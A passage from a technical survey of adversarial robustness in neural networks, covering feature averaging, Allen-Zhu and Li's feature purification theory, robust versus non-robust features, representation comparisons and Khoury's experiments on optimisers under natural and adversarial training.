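The unbiased network in the table assigns a separate neuron to each cluster, but it is almost as fragile as the averaging network because many small activations still add up. A robust network must also suppress these small activations, which a negative bias or a power $q$ of at least 2 can do.

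### Natural training with finer labels

Li and colleagues then kept natural training and the same clustered data, but labeled each example with its cluster number instead of only as positive or negative. The network has a separate output for each of the $k$ clusters. They obtain a binary prediction by adding up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones.

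They prove that, under the same assumptions but with a longer minimum training time, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting binary classifier is almost always right on new examples, even under perturbations of length $\sqrt d/10$. Natural training can therefore reach a robust solution to the binary problem if the training labels distinguish the features that the binary labels merge.

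A network can fit the finer labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct one that predicts the clusters almost perfectly, with loss close to zero, but gives every neuron a large share of the class average. Perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ still defeat it. Gradient descent's implicit bias leads to the robust network instead, although the same bias produced a fragile solution with binary labels.

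#### Experiments on images

To look for averaging in image networks, Li and colleagues merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the last five into another. They pretrained a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, then replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons. They used the average internal representation of each original class as that class's feature. After training on the two merged labels, each neuron's weights were about equally aligned with all five features from one merged class. After training on all ten labels, each group of neurons aligned mainly with one feature.

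Pretraining had separated the ten classes, so this experiment shows how the last layers combine features that are already distinct. It doesn't show that a network trained only on two labels would form those features. A second test gave a similar pattern with 1,000 neurons on top of image representations from CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text.

To test robustness, they trained ResNet18 networks from scratch with either two or ten labels and evaluated both as binary classifiers. The binary task was odd versus even digits on MNIST and the two merged classes on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks of increasing radius, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

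The improvement is relative to an unusually coarse task. Ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 already uses ten labels, and networks trained that way, such as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, still fail under simple attacks. If averaging also explains that failure, the network must be averaging features within a class. Li and colleagues conjecture something similar, that a network blends many local, meaningful features into one fragile feature. They cite earlier work in which labelling the parts of an object made recognition substantially more robust. That result fits the conjecture but does not establish that averaging causes the fragility.

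### Other optimisers and other networks

Vardi and colleagues argue that training converges to a KKT point and that every KKT point is fragile. Later work has extended the convergence claim much further than the fragility claim.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved that steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps, leads homogeneous networks to KKT points of a margin problem that measures the weights in the corresponding norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies Adam and the newer optimiser Muon on smooth networks, using the same kind of margin problem. But the proof that KKT points are fragile relies on the exact form that the $\ell_2$ norm gives to each neuron's weights, so it does not apply to other norms. Convergence to a KKT point therefore does not show whether such optimisers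 reach more robust or less robust networks.

The result carries over to any optimiser that reaches KKT points of the $\ell_2$ problem. According to *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020), RMSProp and a version of Adam reach such points, while AdaGrad does not. So if RMSProp trains a two-layer ReLU network to such a point on nearly orthogonal data within the size limit, the network is vulnerable to the same perturbation $z$. In Khoury's linear regression problem, by contrast, adaptive methods and gradient descent reached solutions with very different robustness.

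Many practical networks are not homogeneous, for example because they have biases in several layers or connections that skip layers. In 2022 Vardi wrote that their implicit bias was not well understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since shown, under certain assumptions and by comparing the network with a homogeneous counterpart, that the normalised weights late in training approximately satisfy KKT conditions for a margin problem. This extends the first half of the argument, that training leads to KKT points, to a wider class of networks. The second half, that those points are fragile, remains a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks, and none of these works proves it for deeper or non-homogeneous ones.

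### Adversarial training on such data

The theorems so far concern natural training. Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training with PGD on their synthetic clusters, using a network of 100 neurons and 1,000 examples. With 10 centres of length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, Min and Vidal's critical radii work out to about 17.5 for the averaging network and 39 for one that detects the centres separately. Li and colleagues trained at radii of 20 and 40.

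The larger radius gave the best robustness. The neurons tended to align with individual centres, though less cleanly than after natural training with cluster labels. Adversarial training produced networks that were much more robust than those from natural training with binary labels and slightly less robust than those from natural training with cluster labels. So on data where natural training learns averages, adversarial training moved towards the kind of solution that natural training misses.

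The perturbation radii may explain this result. An averaging network cannot withstand perturbations of length 20 or 40, so its adversarial loss must stay high. It can withstand perturbations well below 17.5, where a low adversarial loss would not require separate features. Adversarial training should then be able to stay with the averaging solution, but the experiment did not test a radius that small.

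There is less theory for this side of the comparison. Lyu and Zhu (2022) proved in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial training of a deep linear network on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction of the original, unperturbed data. Natural and adversarial training therefore reach the same direction in deep linear networks, as they do in a single linear layer under $\ell_2$ perturbations. Lyu and Zhu also extended the analysis to nonlinear homogeneous networks, where the corresponding problem maximises the margin on adversarial examples.

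Such a result describes the late phase of training. In Lyu and Li's version for natural training, the network must fit its data before the margin starts to grow. In adversarial training, it must fit the perturbed data, and a network that does so against exact worst-case perturbations is robust by definition. On clustered data, the difficult step is to show that gradient descent reaches this fit from a small random initialization, where every neuron starts by learning the class average.

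*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* proves that adversarial training does reach a robust network, but for different data, which combine robust features with fragile ones that also predict the label. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of "feature purification" assumes another kind of data, in which each input combines a few hidden features. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyzes linear predictors under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, extending convergence tools from natural training to the adversarial logistic loss.

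For nearly orthogonal data and orthogonal clusters, theorems establish that a robust natural solution exists and that natural training does not find it. The evidence that adversarial training moves towards this solution is experimental. None of these works proves that adversarial training finds the robust network on nearly orthogonal data, or that it learns separate centres on orthogonal clusters.

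## What adversarial training changes in a network's learned features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are sparse combinations of hidden features. They prove that natural training on such data produces an accurate but fragile network, and that further training on adversarial examples makes that network robust. They stress that the robust network is also a global optimum of the natural objective, and that gradient descent's implicit bias keeps natural training from finding it.

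"Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" argues that adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature that natural training has already learned, rather than learning new robust features or removing fragile ones. It calls this feature purification. If real networks behave this way, the two kinds of training reach solutions that are close together, though only the adversarially trained one resists attack.

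### Inputs made of a few features

The data follow the sparse-coding model, which researchers often use for images, text and speech. The input space has $d$ dimensions and contains $d$ orthogonal directions $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of length 1, the features. Each input has the form

$$x = \sum_{j} z_j M_j + \xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero in any one input, with $k$ below $\sqrt d$. A nonzero coefficient has a size between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^* z_j$, where the weights $w_j^*$ all have similar sizes. Every feature therefore matters about equally for the label, but most are absent from any given input.

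Without noise, a linear classifier can compute this label exactly, but it is easy to attack. Its output typically has magnitude about 1. Moving the input along $\sum_j w_j^* M_j$ changes all $d$ terms at once, so a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ can flip most of its predictions.

A ReLU network can do much better by ignoring small coefficients:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j^* \left[\max(0,\, M_j^\top x - b) - \max(0,\, -M_j^\top x - b)\right], \qquad b \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt k} .$$

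Each feature has a pair of neurons that stay off unless the absolute value of the feature's coefficient exceeds the threshold $b$. A perturbation much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$ cannot switch on the neurons of an absent feature, and it has only a small total effect on the $k$ features present. The network therefore withstands such perturbations on almost all inputs, and according to Allen-Zhu and Li, no classifier can withstand substantially larger ones.

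### How dense mixtures build up

Natural training comes close to this network. At a small random initialisation, some neurons happen to align slightly better with one feature than neurons usually do. That alignment grows faster than the others until the neuron points mainly along its feature. But it also picks up a little of everything else. Up to scaling, a typical neuron of this kind ends up with the weights

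$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right)\sum_{j' \ne j} w_{j'}^* M_{j'} ,$$

where $\Theta(k/d)$ stands for a quantity of roughly that size. The sum is the dense mixture. It contains a tiny amount of every other feature.

The mixture comes from the gradient. Each step of gradient descent adds to a neuron's weights an average of $y\,x$ over the examples that activate the neuron, weighted toward examples the network fits badly. Leaving noise aside, each example contributes an amount proportional to $y\sum_j w_j^* z_j$ along the direction $\sum_j w_j^* M_j$. Since $y$ is the sign of $\sum_j w_j^* z_j$, the contribution is never negative, so this direction accumulates in every neuron.

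Each step of gradient descent depends only on whether a small change improves the fit. A classifier that used only the dense direction would perform badly when the noise is about as large as the signal, but the direction still correlates with the label, so gradient descent keeps adding to it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that this happens even if training starts from the pure features $M_j$. This resembles the feature averaging that gradient descent produces on clustered data, except that here each neuron still specialises in one feature.

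A simplified example shows how such a small component can matter so much. Suppose $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $k = 400$, every $w_j^*$ is 1, every nonzero coefficient is $\pm 0.05$, and there is no noise. The threshold $b$ is then 0.025. The table compares a network of pure features with one whose neurons also contain dense mixtures with weights of exactly $k/d = 0.0004$.

| | Pure features | With dense mixtures |
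|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a neuron and its feature | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Typical size of the output on a clean example | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Change in output under a dense perturbation of length 0.01 | 0.004 | 1.60 |

On clean examples, the mixtures shift each neuron's input by only about 0.0004, far too little to switch a neuron on or off. The sum of the shifts has the same sign as the correct label, so the two networks make identical predictions.

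The dense perturbation changes every coefficient by 0.00001. In the second network, a million of these changes add up to 0.004 in each neuron's mixture, and the 400 active neurons together shift the output by 1.6, which flips about 98% of the labels. The best attack of the same length on the pure network concentrates on the 400 features that are present. It shifts the output by 0.2 and flips about 30% of the labels.

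### What the theorems prove, and under which assumptions

According to the theorem on natural training, the network reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy on new data but nearly zero robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$. This holds even with unlimited data, with weight decay, or with a number of training steps that grows faster than any polynomial in $d$. A single attack direction, which depends only on the data and the label, works against every network that natural training produces, as was also true for nearly orthogonal data.

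The mixtures barely correlate with clean examples, so gradient descent on clean examples does almost nothing to remove them. They correlate strongly with adversarial examples, where they cause errors that training can reduce. In the second theorem, training starts from the naturally trained weights and uses perturbations from the fast gradient method, a one-step attack. The network becomes robust on nearly all new inputs against every perturbation within the radius, including ones that a one-step attack would not find. The weights barely move during this training, as the sum of their squared changes is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length.

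Part of the robust solution is built into the proof. The neurons' thresholds rise on a fixed schedule and training changes only the incoming weights, although Allen-Zhu and Li say that the thresholds would grow by themselves with enough noise of a certain kind.

The mechanism also requires sparse features. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) explains that if all the features are always active, they all contribute to the adversarial loss together, so separating them in the hidden neurons brings no benefit. Allen-Zhu and Li mention Gaussian-mixture data on which natural training alone achieves the best possible robust accuracy.

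### Why the features have to change

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, on their data, adversarial training cannot make a network robust by only recombining the features of a randomly initialised network. They consider the tangent-kernel approximation, which replaces a network with its first-order expansion around its initial weights. The features of this model are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. These features stay fixed, and training changes only how they are combined.

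The theorem concerns noiseless data in which $k$ is a small power of $d$, all of which a linear classifier can label correctly. But even at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1/k^{100}$, every tangent-kernel model has a robust error of at least about one half, which is no better than guessing. The same bound holds for linear classifiers and for polynomials of any constant degree. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes the ReLU network robust up to a radius of about $1/k^{1.76}$.

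In a linear model, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change the output by about $d\varepsilon$ by moving all $d$ coefficients by $\varepsilon$, even though only $k$ features are present. A robust model has to suppress these many small changes while still responding to the few large coefficients. ReLU neurons can do this with their thresholds, but simpler models, such as linear ones, cannot.

The bound does not apply to features a network has already learned. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested such features on CIFAR-10 in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They froze a ResNet-18's tangent features at initialisation, after natural training and after adversarial training, then ran adversarial training on top of each frozen set with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255.

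| Features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at initialisation | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Frozen after natural training | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Frozen after adversarial training | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Not frozen (ordinary adversarial training) | 81.6% | 51.8% |

The failure of the initial features agrees with the lower bound. The success of the naturally learned features is surprising because it suggests that natural training already learns all the features a robust classifier needs but combines them badly. However, Loo and colleagues warn that their PGD attack was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against these linearised ones. The 24-point gain over ordinary adversarial training may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

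They also switched a network from natural to adversarial training halfway through. The tangent kernel changed after the switch, but much less than at the start of natural training. They infer that the naturally learned kernel is closer to the adversarially learned kernel than to the initial one, which fits the idea of purification.

### Measurements on AlexNet and ResNet-34

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10. For each neuron they compared the weights at initialisation, after natural training, and after adversarial training that started from the natural weights. Their measure of correlation is the absolute cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. The purification principle predicts that, for most neurons,

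- the natural and the adversarial weights both correlate weakly with the initial weights, for example below 0.2;
- a neuron's natural and adversarial weights correlate strongly with each other, for example above 0.8;
- the weights of different neurons correlate weakly, again below about 0.2.

The paper reports that both networks fit this pattern. In the ResNet-34 experiments, the naturally trained networks had clean accuracy above 80% and robust accuracy of 0%. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was above 65% and robust accuracy above 42%, against an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 1.

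The low correlation with initialisation rules out the trivial explanation that all the weights stay close together because neither kind of training moves them far. Natural training moves the weights a long way, and adversarial training then moves them a much shorter distance.

#### How much the starting point contributes

The experiment's design favours finding that the robust network is close to the natural one, because an optimiser that starts from a perfect or near-perfect fit can usually reach many robust solutions and tends to stop at a nearby one. A robust network trained from random weights need not resemble any particular natural network neuron by neuron, and Allen-Zhu and Li chose to start from a naturally trained network partly because that comparison would be so hard to make. They expect adversarial training from random weights to avoid the dense mixtures from the start, but the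 correlations do not test this.

Two further choices work in the same direction. For ResNet-34, they examined one layer at a time, with all earlier layers frozen at the same weights during both kinds of training. They also stopped adversarial training once the network matched the accuracy of an earlier adversarially trained one. They explain that weight decay might otherwise make neurons drift too far, and that two neurons could even swap positions, which would destroy the correlation without changing the network's function.

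The starting weights make little difference to accuracy. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255, a ResNet-34 adversarially trained from random weights reached 71.6% clean and 45.7% robust accuracy. Starting from naturally trained weights, it reached 73.7% and 46.0%. Two networks with such similar scores may still be quite different solutions.

#### Close weights and different functions

Two networks can have highly correlated weights and still compute qualitatively different functions. In the million-dimensional example above, a neuron with its dense mixture has a cosine of 0.93 with the pure feature, yet the two networks respond to the same perturbation with changes of 1.6 and 0.004. All the neurons contain nearly the same mixture, so their errors add up instead of cancelling, an effect that comparing neurons one by one cannot reveal.

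A cosine of 0.8 also allows substantial change, since 36% of one vector's squared length is then perpendicular to the other vector. The theorem describes a much smaller change, with a cosine that approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

The correlations show that adversarial training can produce a robust network without relearning its features from scratch. They are weaker evidence about whether the result is the same kind of solution, because the natural network and the adversarially trained network derived from it behave so differently.

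#### Other signs of purification

If adversarial training removes dense mixtures, attacks on the network should look different. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by rebuilding perturbations from a robust network's features, using the Lasso to keep the number of features small. Perturbations that fooled natural networks took many features to rebuild, while those that fooled robust networks took fewer and looked more like parts of real images. Reconstructing clean images also took fewer robust features than natural ones.

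Features learned through adversarial training also look more recognisable when visualised. One can start from a random image and repeatedly adjust it to excite a chosen neuron. For deep layers of natural networks, this usually produces something like noise unless one adds extra constraints, but for robust networks it produces recognisable shapes. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) shows that one can also approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal representation of it. Loo and colleagues found a similar contrast in the main directions of the tangent kernel, which looked like noise at initialisation, showed some edges after natural training, and resembled whole object classes after adversarial training.

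These observations support the claim that adversarial training changes features in a consistent way, but they do not show that dense mixtures are the cause. Any process that makes a network less sensitive to noise-like patterns could have similar effects.

### Natural training on top of robust layers

If gradient descent creates the fragile components, it should create them again whenever natural training resumes. Part of Allen-Zhu and Li's layer-by-layer experiment tests this. They trained a ResNet-34 adversarially for 50 epochs, froze its early layers, reset the later ones to random weights, and trained those naturally for another 50 epochs. Robust accuracy returned to 0%, although the early layers still computed robust features.

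Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, found that robustness depends on how much of the network is retrained. They divided an adversarially trained Wide ResNet into 17 blocks, reset the last few and trained only those on natural images. The network stayed robust when they retrained just the final blocks, and became slightly more robust when they retrained only the last normalisation and classification layers. Robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

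Their learning rate of 0.001 was a hundredth of the initial rate in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, which may explain part of the difference. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that natural retraining of just the last layer, the linear classifier, improved clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by even more.

Robust features can carry robustness to a new task. Shafahi and colleagues froze the features of a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 and naturally trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The resulting network reached 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy, compared with 83.1% and 0% when the features came from natural training. So natural training can reach a robust solution when robust features are frozen and only the final layer is trained, but the robustness is lost once natural training can change enough of the network.

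### Robust and non-robust features

Another line of work describes naturally and adversarially trained networks as relying on different information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation. Nothing in natural training favours robust features, so the network also uses non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises a network for depending on these.

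"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" showed experimentally that non-robust features are predictive. The researchers perturbed each training image slightly until a naturally trained network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet a network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in real images.

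A second experiment used training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network represents. Natural training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. As with the finer labels on clustered data, changing the training data let natural training find a more robust solution.

The two accounts use "feature" in partly different senses. Allen-Zhu and Li use it for a neuron's weight vector, which can contain both a robust and a fragile part. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, the dense direction $\sum_j w_j^* M_j$ is a useful non-robust feature, because it correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. Removing the mixtures from all neurons therefore changes every feature slightly in Allen-Zhu and Li's sense, but removes a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

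Studies disagree about whether adversarial training removes whole features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small models to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In one dataset, 30 features had large values, representing robust features, and 70 had small values, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels tested, whereas natural training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

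This result depends heavily on the construction. The large features could reach 6 and the small ones only 0.2, while the attack radius was about 1, a tenth of the average input length. The adversary could therefore overwrite any small feature completely, so a model gains little by encoding one, whereas purifying a feature only makes sense if part of it can survive the attack.

#### Fewer features, or more

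In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share directions and interfere with one another, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found that adversarial training reduces the number of features per dimension in toy models.

In larger networks, the effect of adversarial training on the number of features varies with the number of classes and the network's width. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated the number of features in image networks with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. With two classes, adversarial training raised the estimate to as much as twice its level under natural training,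 while with ten classes it could lower the estimate by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them.

The absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's set-up, but Bereska and colleagues consider comparisons under the same set-up meaningful. If the direction of the change depends on the task and the network's size, then neither "adversarial training removes features" nor "adversarial training only purifies features" holds for all networks.

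### Comparing representations

Weights are hard to compare across separate training runs, so several studies compare what the layers compute. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives two layers a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Reordering the neurons or rotating the representation does not change the score.

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare the representations of natural and adversarially trained networks with otherwise identical set-ups. Their two Wide ResNets both classified 100% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly, so both belong to the natural solution set. But their representations of clean images were very dissimilar across the layers, and the same was true on two subsets of ImageNet.

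Variation between training runs does not seem to explain all of this. In a comparison on adversarial images, two networks trained the same way had similar early layers, even when their widths differed, but the similarity between a robust and a natural network fell sharply right after the first layer.

This is hard to reconcile with purification as the whole explanation. In the sparse-coding theory, dense mixtures hardly affect clean examples, so removing them should leave clean representations and clean accuracy almost unchanged. In Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments, natural training of a ResNet-34 gave 93.9% clean test accuracy, but adversarial training starting from naturally trained weights gave between 65.5% and 83.9%, depending on the attack. On real images, adversarial training evidently also changes parts of the network that matter for clean inputs.

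Robust networks also differ from one another. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested an earlier claim that they converge on nearly the same representation. On ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased, by four different measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, most measures showed no clear trend. The models' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness rose. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. So adversarial training does not lead to one particular robust solution, and how much a robust solution differs from a natural one may depend on which two networks are compared.

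#### A language model trained both ways

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) contains the most controlled comparison of internal mechanisms so far. Elimadi continued training two identical copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the same billion tokens of text. One copy trained naturally, and the other also trained on perturbations of its input token vectors. An attack raised the natural copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by only 0.36.

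Both versions of the model remained almost perfect at completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, with accuracies of 99.6% and 99.4%, but the robust version used fewer features to do so. In sparse autoencoders trained separately on each version, 1,612 features were active at the relevant positions in the natural model and 1,196 in the robust one, or 26% fewer.

Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces the behaviour. To recover 70% of it, the natural version needed 512 connections and the robust version needed 1,000. At 85%, both needed about 1,000. At 95%, the natural version needed 16,000 and the robust version needed 2,000.

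Both versions started from the same weights, which should make them more similar, as in the image experiments. The differences in mechanism are therefore more informative than similarity would have been. These differences concern a single behaviour that both versions perform well. On a second task, comparing years, adversarial training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.44, so the smaller number of active features there may only reflect a weaker ability.

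## Naturally and adversarially trained image networks compared

Unlike in linear regression, nobody can write down the solutions an image network might reach, so researchers train networks of the same architecture on the same images, some naturally and some adversarially, and measure how they differ. Accuracy on the unperturbed training images is the measurement closest to Khoury's question, because it determines whether a network is in the natural solution set.

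### Fit to the clean training images

Some adversarially trained networks fit every clean training image, as the Wide ResNet of Cianfarani and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. When a study does not report clean training accuracy, robust training accuracy gives a lower bound on it, but the bound is only approximate when the attack is PGD.

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, and measured their robust training accuracy. The widening factor multiplies the number of filters in each layer. The last column below converts each accuracy into the maximum number of the 50,000 clean training images that the network could have mislabelled.

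| Widening factor | Robust training accuracy | Possible clean training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% | up to 17,905 |
| 2 | 79.82% | up to 10,090 |
| 5 | 97.37% | up to 1,315 |
| 10 | 99.57% | up to 215 |

The widest network is in the natural solution set or very close to it. The bound is too weak to show whether the same is true of the narrowest network, although that network clearly did not reach a robust fit.

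Li and Li adversarially trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, starting from a very small one. Up to eight times the original size, the trained network gave every image the same label, although natural training can produce an accurate classifier at these sizes. These small networks therefore ended far outside the natural solution set. At 12 and 16 times the original size, robust training accuracy jumped to above 99%.

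Small robust networks may exist even where direct adversarial training fails to find them. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that one can obtain them by removing weights from large robust networks. They also describe one way that direct training fails, which starts with ReLU neurons that output zero for every training image. These dead neurons are insensitive to perturbations, so adversarial training tends to favour them. If a whole layer dies, the later layers receive a constant input and the earlier ones receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. This usually happens when the network is narrow and the perturbation radius is large.

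*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network reaches a small robust training loss on suitably separated data. A network with a small enough robust loss is also in the natural solution set. However, the width the proof requires grows exponentially as the separation shrinks, so the theorem is weak evidence about networks of ordinary size.

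The radius and the length of training also matter. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a larger radius gave smaller initial gradients, and robust training error fell more slowly over the first 2,000 updates. So a network trained at a large radius needs longer to fit its data. But practitioners often stop adversarial training early, because robust accuracy on new images can fall while the fit to the training data is still improving. Stopping early can leave a network outside a set that it would have entered later.

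On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can also end outside the natural solution set. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a VGG network at 8/255. It had a higher clean training error than its natural counterpart, so its error was above zero.

### Khoury's comparison of optimisers

Khoury asked whether adversarial training makes the choice of optimiser irrelevant for networks, as it almost always does for linear regression under $\ell_2$ perturbations. Khoury used 150 of the experiment's 190 networks to choose learning rates and momentum on 5,000 held-out images. The test results come from the other 40, half of which were naturally trained.

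Khoury trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. He trained each from the same initial weights with five optimisers: two non-adaptive (plain SGD and SGD with momentum) and three adaptive (Adam, RMSprop and Adagrad). For adversarial training, the $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.3 and the $\ell_2$ radius 1.5 on MNIST, and they were 8/255 and 30/255 on CIFAR-10. An image counted as misclassified at a given radius if any of several PGD attacks, or a gradient-free attack, succeeded.

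Comparing networks at a single radius would be arbitrary for natural networks, which train against no radius at all. Khoury therefore used the normalised area under the robustness curve,

$$\text{NAUC} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon ,$$

where $\text{acc}(\varepsilon)$ is robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$. A network with 90% accuracy up to half of $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and none beyond it would score 0.45.

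| Data and attack | Training | SGD | Momentum | Adam | RMSprop | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | Natural | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | Adversarial | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | Natural | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | Natural | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
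| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | Adversarial | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Natural | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | Adversarial | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Khoury concluded that adversarial training reduces the optimiser's influence without removing it. On MNIST, the gap in scores between the best and worst optimisers shrank from 0.11 to 0.05 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and from 0.08 to 0.05 under $\ell_2$ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gap stayed at 0.04 for both norms but shrank relative to the scores. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the best naturally trained network scored three times as high as the worst, while the best adversarially trained network scored about a fifth higher than the worst.

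At a single radius, the remaining differences between optimizers can be large. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 45% using SGD with momentum and 34% using RMSprop. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, robust accuracy was 91.5% using SGD and 83.5% using Adagrad.

Non-adaptive optimisers had the best score in all four comparisons of adversarially trained networks, though RMSprop tied with momentum in one. The results for naturally trained networks are less consistent. RMSprop gave the most robust network on MNIST under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and Adagrad the most robust one on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ attacks. Khoury's linear example, in which adaptive methods reach a much more fragile solution, therefore does not predict the ranking for image networks. Each score comes from one network, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance. Khoury also searched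 fewer settings for adversarial training because it took about ten times as long as natural training.

The optimiser and the schedule for the perturbation radius both affect which solution adversarial training reaches. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10, either with a constant radius of 8/255 or with one that rose gradually from zero to 8/255, so both runs ended up minimising the same adversarial loss. The error rate on clean test images was 28.3% with the constant radius and 23.6% with the rising one. Under a strong attack, the error rates were almost the same, at 58.2% and 57.7%.

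These experiments show that the uniqueness Khoury proved for linear regression does not extend to image networks in practice. Because they measure behaviour on test images, they do not show which of the networks fit the clean training set.

### Paths between trained networks

Another way to compare two networks is to look at the networks between them in weight space, where each network is a point whose coordinates are its weights. Networks on the straight line between two trained networks usually perform badly. In 2018 two research groups found that two trained networks can often be connected by a curved path along which the loss stays nearly constant, a property called mode connectivity.

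Zhao and colleagues used a simple family of curves. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two trained networks, the curve is

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,c + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

The ends stay fixed, and training adjusts only the control point $c$, which bends the curve. Each training step draws a random $t$, computes the loss of the network $\phi(t)$ and changes $c$ to lower that loss. A barrier is a stretch of the path where the loss rises well above its level at the ends.

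#### From a natural network to a robust one

Zhao and colleagues connected three kinds of pairs of VGG networks on CIFAR-10: two naturally trained networks, two adversarially trained networks, and one of each. They trained the paths between the networks on the natural loss, using the whole training set, then attacked nine networks from each path with PGD at 8/255.

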